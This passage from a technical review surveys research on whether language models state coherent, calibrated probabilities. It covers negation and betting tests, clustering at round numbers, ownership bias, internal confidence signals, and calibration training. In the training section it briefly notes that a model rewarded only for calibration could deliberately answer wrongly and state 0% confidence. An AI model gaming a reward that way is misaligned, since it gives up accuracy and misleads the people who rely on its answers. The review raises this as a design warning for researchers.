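TypeSafe describes Jev's training only as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions and has not published its architecture. More extreme answers leave less room for error, but this does not fully explain Jev's smaller violations. On 253 pairs where Jev and the first-token readout gave similar probabilities to "the label is X", the average violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for the readout.

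Jev is still not coherent. Slight variation between its answers to identical requests would produce a violation of only about 0.013, a fifth of what Li and colleagues measured. The main fault is that its yes/no probabilities for single labels are too high, averaging 0.380 when coherence requires one third. The probabilities for the three labels therefore add up to 1.14 on average, and the total exceeds 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Jev's yes/no probability for a label also differs by 0.09 on average from its multiple-choice probability for the same label, so a cut-off chosen for one format should not be reused in the other. The multiple-choice question is better for getting a distribution over several options, because its probabilities always add up to 1.

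Most of Jev's negation errors occur when its probability for the label is near 0.5. The average violation was 0.142 when that probability was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away.

The study has no paraphrase control, so some of these violations may reflect sensitivity to wording instead of a problem with negation. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event here, but the average difference between Jev's probabilities for them was 0.060, almost as large as its negation error. The study also tested only one language model, without reasoning. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

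### Early results on stated probabilities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics. The models stated probabilities for single events and for combinations such as "A and B". The researchers then added and subtracted these numbers in ways that should always give zero, for example

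P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The first expression has two positive and two negative terms, and expressions balanced like this averaged near zero. Expressions with one extra positive term, like the second, came out too high, and those with two extra came out higher still. People show the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

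One explanation Zhu and Griffiths consider is that the models, like people, pull every estimate towards 0.5. Suppose a model reports 0.8p + 0.1 when its underlying probability is p, and the three underlying probabilities in the second expression are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The model then reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the expression equals 0.10 instead of 0. A negation test would miss this error because the reports for p and 1 − p still add up to 1.

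### Betting against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar applied their measure to share price forecasts. They gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. They combined four basic ranges into 14 events and asked about each one in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users. In one case, the stated probabilities for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the stated probability for the two ranges combined was 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A trader betting on these three events could guarantee a profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

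Across 100 combinations of stock and day, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Further tests used only GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, presumably because the model could make its answers fit together. Adding irrelevant notes from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," increased the incoherence, sometimes tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one giving a gut feeling of 70%. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, since 95% of the answers were identical every time.

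### Reasoning through an unknown fact

Many current models pass simple checks but fail when a probability depends on something they must infer. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this using the law of total probability, the last rule in the table at the start of this section. One item contains conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close. How likely closure is depends on whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless, which the model has to judge from the newspaper's record. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the newspaper is careful, 0.114 that the plant closes if it is, and 0.374 that the plant closes if it isn't. The overall probability of closure is therefore

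0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each model for all these probabilities in separate conversations and compared its direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The gaps in the table are in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting inconsistency from random variation. The third column estimates the gap that remains after removing variation between wordings. It uses a different kind of average on a smaller set of questions, so its values can be larger than those in the second column.

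| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | no |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | yes |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | yes |

The difference between the top two models is too small to be meaningful. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scatter around a coherent value, so averaging over several wordings would help. Averaging would leave most of Gemini's inconsistency in place, and no fixed correction would remove it, because its direction varies from item to item.

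All seven models did well when the problem was a simple calculation with every number given. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and within each model, the wording that prompted more reasoning made answers neither more nor less coherent.

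Large gaps were a useful warning sign. Answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with gaps up to 0.1. Part of this difference is inevitable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the two disagreed strongly, the estimate implied by the model's other answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and only 28% of the time for Haiku.

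### Success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found much larger violations of the simple negation rule on vaguer questions. They asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as whether someone passes an exam. Their score is

score = success − (100 − failure) = success + failure − 100.

The average ranged from +16.6 percentage points for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 −5.1. When the question gave the relevant percentage, the score was zero for every model. This may explain why the models in Potash's study, which had records to work from, passed such checks.

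A positive score means only that the probabilities a model states for success and failure add up to more than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism, but swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged. A model that states 70% for success and 45% for failure scores +15, and so does one that states 45% for success and 70% for failure. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored +13.1, gave both outcomes more than 50% on average, and Cho and Koshiyama themselves call this joint inflation.

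Chat training lowered the score in all five Qwen models tested, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. The researchers ran two more tests on five models. These models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone in only 0% to 10% of cases. But when the researchers added pieces of evidence one at a time, all pointing the same way, the probability moved in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of cases.

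### Rewording the prompt or the answer

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much confidence scores depend on wording in nine models, from OLMo-2 7B to GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions. The first two columns of numbers are average standard deviations, where lower is better. The third shows how much more a score changes between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, so higher is better.

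| Score | Variation across prompts | Variation across equivalent answers | Response to a different answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.729 |
| Stated probability | 0.096 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.629 |
| P(True) | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.229 | 0.774 |
| Random number | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.489 |

Stated probabilities seem to depend most on the prompt, but the scores in the first column were not all tested with the same kind of prompt change. For stated probabilities, Xia and colleagues varied the question about confidence. They changed the scale, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or asked for a phrase such as "Highly Likely". For one of GPT-4o's answers, the stated probability ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across these changes. For the other two scores, they varied only the instruction to answer the question, for instance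 by asking for "minimal words". When they did the same for stated probabilities, the variation fell to 0.032, less than for either of the other scores. Stated probabilities are therefore sensitive mainly to the wording of the question about confidence.

Stated probabilities barely changed between equivalent answers, but mostly because they barely changed between any answers. GPT-4o gave several forms of the correct answer "ovary" a probability of 0.90, and the wrong answer "Fallopian" 0.95. The token score, which depends on wording, varied from 0.44 to 0.80 between forms of the correct answer. Across all models, stated probabilities changed less than random numbers did when the meaning changed. The small variation in stated probabilities across equivalent answers also depends on which forms the models produced, since Kim and Kang found a larger difference between familiar and unfamiliar forms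 of correct answers.

### Coherent but useless probabilities

A model can pass every coherence test and still be useless. In the test by Li and colleagues, a model that ignored the items and always assigned a probability of one third to "the label is X" and two thirds to "the label is not X" would have made no errors. Confident mistakes can also be coherent, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

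Coherence has a limited connection with accuracy. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. In Nicole's case, changing 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.625 and 0.375 lowers the total squared error from 0.293 to 0.281 if she burns, and from 0.793 to 0.781 if she doesn't. The error falls slightly in both cases, but the new numbers may still be far from the truth.

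Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared three scores for the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking: stated probability, a version of P(True), and how often each answer appeared in 16 samples. The first two were close to 1 for almost every answer, including different answers to the same question, so the stated probabilities of a question's different answers added up to about 6 on average instead of 1.

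Extreme scores can still pass other consistency tests. For example, anyone who knows when the director of *Fight Club* was born should also be able to say when David Fincher was born, if told that he directed the film. Matta and colleagues therefore expected confidence to be at least as high on the second question. Stated probabilities and P(True) rarely broke this rule because they were near 1 for both questions. Sampled answer frequency broke it 31% of the time.

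Breaking this rule is not always incoherent. A model might wrongly identify Ridley Scott as the director of *Fight Club* and have high confidence in Scott's year of birth but low confidence in Fincher's. It could then consistently give a higher confidence for the birth year of the film's director than for Fincher's. The 31% figure may include such cases.

Matta and colleagues also studied changes that improve calibration. This table includes results for several older Llama models and others, and lower values are better throughout.

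| Change | Calibration error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step | 0.271 to 0.212 | gap between reworded questions: 0.498 to 0.488; gap on two-step questions: 0.244 to 0.144 |
| Training Llama 3.1 70B further on human preferences | 0.365 to 0.325 | gap on two-step questions: 15% larger |
| Taking 16 samples instead of 4, average of six models | 0.436 to 0.339 | gap between reworded questions: 0.438 to 0.508 |

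They conclude that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged. Their results are more mixed, since step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap on two-step questions by 41%. The evidence is stronger for rewording. When calibration improved, consistency across rewordings barely improved in one experiment and got worse in another.

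## What determines the number a model states

The number a model states could come from an internal assessment of the answer, or from the way people usually express confidence in writing. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that the models of that time had no "internally coherent sense of confidence". They overstated their confidence and often abandoned correct answers when asked to reconsider. Later experiments have found internal signals that influence the number, but models still repeatedly use a small set of values.

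### A few round numbers

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B labeled 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight numbers: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its replies were 95. Across four classification datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen's replies and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

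*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* reported the same pattern in 2023. All the models it tested stated multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%, and the paper suggested that they might be imitating how people express confidence. The pattern persists in newer models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six newer models on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of its replies but was right in 79% of those cases. GPT-5.2 stated 95 in 42% of its replies and was right in 85% of those.

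Dai and Wang also tested whether the models adapted to unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of replies, although they are only 15 of the 74 values. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, replies clustered near the top instead of spreading out. These patterns would not appear if the models converted an internal probability to the requested scale.

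Although the stated numbers clustered, the choice between 90 and 95 still carried information about which answers were right, since the six models' AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on the ordinary scale.

### How ties distort an evaluation

When a classifier passes its least certain cases to a person, the set of values it states limits where the cut-off can go. With Qwen's eight values on the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of the predictions gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, and the next available cut-off rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. Anyone who needed 98% therefore had to reject 39.7%.

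Researchers often summarise such results by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, AUARC. This is the area that Tian and colleagues used, with the horizontal axis reversed. Between two cut-offs, some programs draw a straight line, which credits the method with accuracies that no cut-off can deliver. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps instead, and the choice changed the ranking of methods for Qwen3-32B:

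| Confidence score | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the label in four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated number for the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

The sampled frequency dropped from first place to last. An invented example shows how this can happen. All four samples agree on 80% of the items, and the label is right for 70% of these. These items all score 1, so the system must keep or reject them together. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. A straight line from 0.70 to 1 has an average height of 0.85, while a step stays at 0.70, so the line adds 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 to the area without any improvement in the scores.

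Ties also make ECE unstable. Most groups of similar scores are empty, and a small change in the boundaries between groups can move half the answers from one group to another.

### Weighting the possible digits

When a model writes "95", it also gives some probability to the digits it did not write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to compute an average:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), over the digits d from 0 to 9.

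Suppose a model writes "95" for two different sentences, with these invented probabilities:

| | Tens digit | Units digit | Weighted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 9: 0.98, 8: 0.02 | 5: 0.80, 0: 0.20 | 89.8 + 4.0 = 93.8 |
| Sentence 2 | 9: 0.70, 8: 0.25, 7: 0.05 | 5: 0.80, 0: 0.20 | 86.5 + 4.0 = 90.5 |

The two sentences are no longer tied. The result approximates the average of the numbers the model would write over many samples, but needs only one reply. It isn't exact because the probabilities for the units digit are those that follow a "9", and they might differ after an "8". The formula also works only for two-digit numbers in which each digit is its own token.

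On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different values instead of eight, and the system had to reject only 28.1% of the predictions to reach 98% accuracy. Over the four datasets, it raised AUARC with steps from 0.713 to 0.736, which is about the same as averaging four stated numbers (0.734) but takes about a quarter of the computation. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The hybrid is therefore useful for breaking ties but does not correct overconfidence. Like any token score, it requires access to token probabilities.

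Changing the response scale needs no such access. Dai and Wang compared five scales and found that 0–20 worked best for all six models and for an older seventh. They used metacognitive efficiency, a measure from psychology that is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it carries all the information available. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

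Part of this gain may come from the calculation, which splits the rescaled scores into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95. A cut-off of 0.9 counts 19 and 20 as high on a scale to 20, but only 10 on a scale to 10. Merdjanovska and colleagues found almost no difference between scales of 0–9 and 0–100, with AUARC values of 0.716 and 0.713 for Qwen. The choice of scale is worth testing, but only one study supports 0–20.

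### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

The stated number also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) first separates the effect of chat training on calibration from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks text as the user's or the model's. The table shows ECE on MMLU for the base model, the chat model without its template and the chat model with it, in that order.

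| Model | Probabilities of the answer letters | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 / 0.118 / 0.167 | 0.348 / 0.649 / 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 / 0.080 / 0.109 | 0.173 / 0.214 / 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 / 0.240 / 0.242 | 0.454 / 0.585 / 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 / 0.113 / 0.137 | 0.404 / 0.584 / 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 / 0.384 / 0.421 | 0.456 / 0.713 / 0.713 |
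| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 / 0.223 / 0.245 | 0.521 / 0.547 / 0.677 |

For the letter probabilities, training added 0.131 to ECE on average and the template another 0.027. The stated percentages look much worse, partly because the researchers asked about all four options of every question, so only a quarter of the rated answers were correct. A model that always stated 95% would have an ECE of 0.70.

Across the six models, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when an option was presented as the model's own earlier reply than when the same option was part of the user's message. The difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 11 for GPT-5.2 and 35 for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions.

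Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that a model implicitly treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good. However, the researchers put each option into the model's reply in turn, so the model had not chosen the answers presented as its own. The wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so attribution may not account for the whole difference.

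They advise moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a probability. This lowered ECE by 0.179 on average for stated percentages, mainly by lowering confidence in general, which reduced overconfidence. Their plots show little separation between right and wrong answers under either presentation, so there is no good evidence that the method helps a user tell which answers to trust.

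### Signals inside the model

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the stated number in the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. A mechanism called attention carries information from these activations to later tokens but not to earlier ones, so a token's activations can't depend on anything that comes after it.

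The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on questions from TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's short answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate confidence, ending in "Confidence:". Kumaran and colleagues found information about the model's confidence at the line break right after the answer, before any request for a rating. If the model computed its confidence only on request, that information should first appear at the final colon.

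| Intervention | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | added a pattern that distinguishes high from low confidence to the line break's activations | confidence rose or fell, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 |
| Patching | erased the answer, then restored the original activations at the line break | confidence partly recovered |
| Noising | replaced those activations with an average over other questions | the rating was partly disrupted |
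| Swapping | inserted the line break's activations from another question | confidence moved towards that of the other question |
| Blocking attention | stopped the final colon from reading the line break | the reply changed in up to 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control |

The same changes one token later had no comparable effect. Steering the final colon also worked, but only at later layers (30 to 35). Blocking the colon from directly reading the question and answer changed no more replies than the control did. These results suggest that the model forms an assessment as it reads the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked. However, blocking the line break had an effect only when the prompt was short. With more than a hundred tokens of instructions in between, it had none, perhaps because the information also travelled through the instructions.

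The researchers predicted the model's stated confidence from token likelihood and from the stored signal. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%, or about 75% in a separate test in the paper. Changing the activations at the token just before the answer, which determine the answer's first token, did not affect the stated confidence. The stated confidence therefore depends on more than the probability of the answer's tokens.

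This is good evidence against the idea that the model makes up a number when asked, but it does not show that the stored assessment is accurate. The extra variation could include errors, such as a tendency to give high confidence to any answer on a familiar topic. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. Because the effects were partial, other factors may also influence the number. The main pattern recurred in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, but nobody has shown it in the largest commercial models.

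Evidence for imitation comes from training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the training texts of open models for passages resembling either the question and answer or the request for confidence, and estimated which type had more influence on the stated number. For OLMo2-13B, the passages about confidence more often had the greater influence, while for two 7-billion-parameter models the passages about the subject did. The method finds passages by shared words and uses only ten of each type from each training stage, so the results are weak evidence about where a model's confidence comes from.

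The two explanations are compatible. Patterns learned from text determine which numbers the model chooses from, and an internal assessment may influence which one it picks.

### Reasoning before the number

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue that a model has no usable internal assessment until it has written out some alternatives. They tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing. With about 220 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.72. On factual questions it rose from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so the gain did not come from better answers.

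Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then read only the reasoning and predicted the answer. When the reasoning was long, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty identified wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.85), so the reasoning contained most of the useful information. DeepSeek may still have had an internal signal before it reasoned. A model trained to reason at length may be bad at stating confidence without doing so, and Gemma's confidence was informative without any written reasoning.

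*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, ECE fell from 0.084 for GLM-4 to 0.029 for its reasoning version, and AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.777. The count may be unreliable because the published tables give identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six datasets.

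Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of one model to find out which parts mattered:

| Reasoning on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered more than reasoning explicitly about confidence. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident, but its AUROC rose because it almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and those two values separated correct answers from incorrect ones well. Models without reasoning training also improved after seeing three examples of this style of reasoning. Making the reasoning models reason for longer did not reliably help.

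Later work disagrees about the effect of more reasoning:

- *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how confident experts were in scientific statements. On climate statements, its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21% as the reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens.
- *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning made models surer of their wrong answers. This analysis covered only questions that a model got wrong at every depth, so it could not detect a matching benefit on questions it got right.
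- *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", although the date was wrong.
- *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several correct solutions. With long reasoning, confidence fell as the tasks became harder, while with short reasoning it stayed high.

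Reasoning may help when it brings up real alternatives and hurt when it repeats the same guess. It does not always make much difference. In the classification tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen's AUROC was 0.659 with reasoning and 0.661 without it, and the stated numbers still clustered at round values.

### Training a model to state better probabilities

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. One common reward is

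R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated probability. A correct answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 0.1 earns −0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains from giving answers that are more likely to be correct.

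If training rewarded only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that calibration rewards used alone may reduce accuracy, and that combining them with rewards for correctness can still encourage wrong answers if the design is poor. Researchers must also decide which probability to train. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning (whether the model can solve the question) from confidence after reasoning (whether this particular answer is right).

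The clustering of stated numbers gets in the way of this training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning works on replies that the model actually produces, so it can hardly reinforce a number that the model almost never writes. For a given stated value i, the training signal is

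πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that value, uᵢ its expected reward and J the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 0.95 or 0.30. The signal in favour of 0.30 is about 160 times stronger if the model states it 20% of the time than if it does so 0.1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target confidence, which is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.4, so a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The model then trains on equal numbers of replies for each target value. It learns the confidence from all replies but the reasoning only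 from correct ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics, then tested it on eight other mathematics datasets and eight datasets of a different kind, mostly factual questions. In the table, RLCR is reinforcement learning with the reward above.

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | New kinds of question: ECE | New kinds of question: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
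| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The reduction in overconfidence carried over to new kinds of question, though ECE remained about twice as high there as on mathematics. The improvement in ranking carried over much less. With both stages, AUROC rose by 0.144 on mathematics but only 0.056 on the new questions. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on the new questions, so the model's stated confidence had fallen overall without getting better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

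Adding CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC on both groups of datasets for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With C3RL, however, AUROC on new kinds of question was still below that of the untrained model, at 0.630. Accuracy on these questions hardly changed with RLCR and CalibSFT, going from 45.4% before training to 45.7%. In a smaller test on Gemma4-E2B, using CalibSFT before RLCR also lowered ECE and raised AUROC on both familiar and new kinds of question. Both models are small, so the results may not hold for leading models.

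*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model so that the spread of its sampled answers matches its uncertainty, instead of having it state a number. The paper reports gains that extend to new datasets. To learn how confident the model is, a user has to sample several answers to each question.
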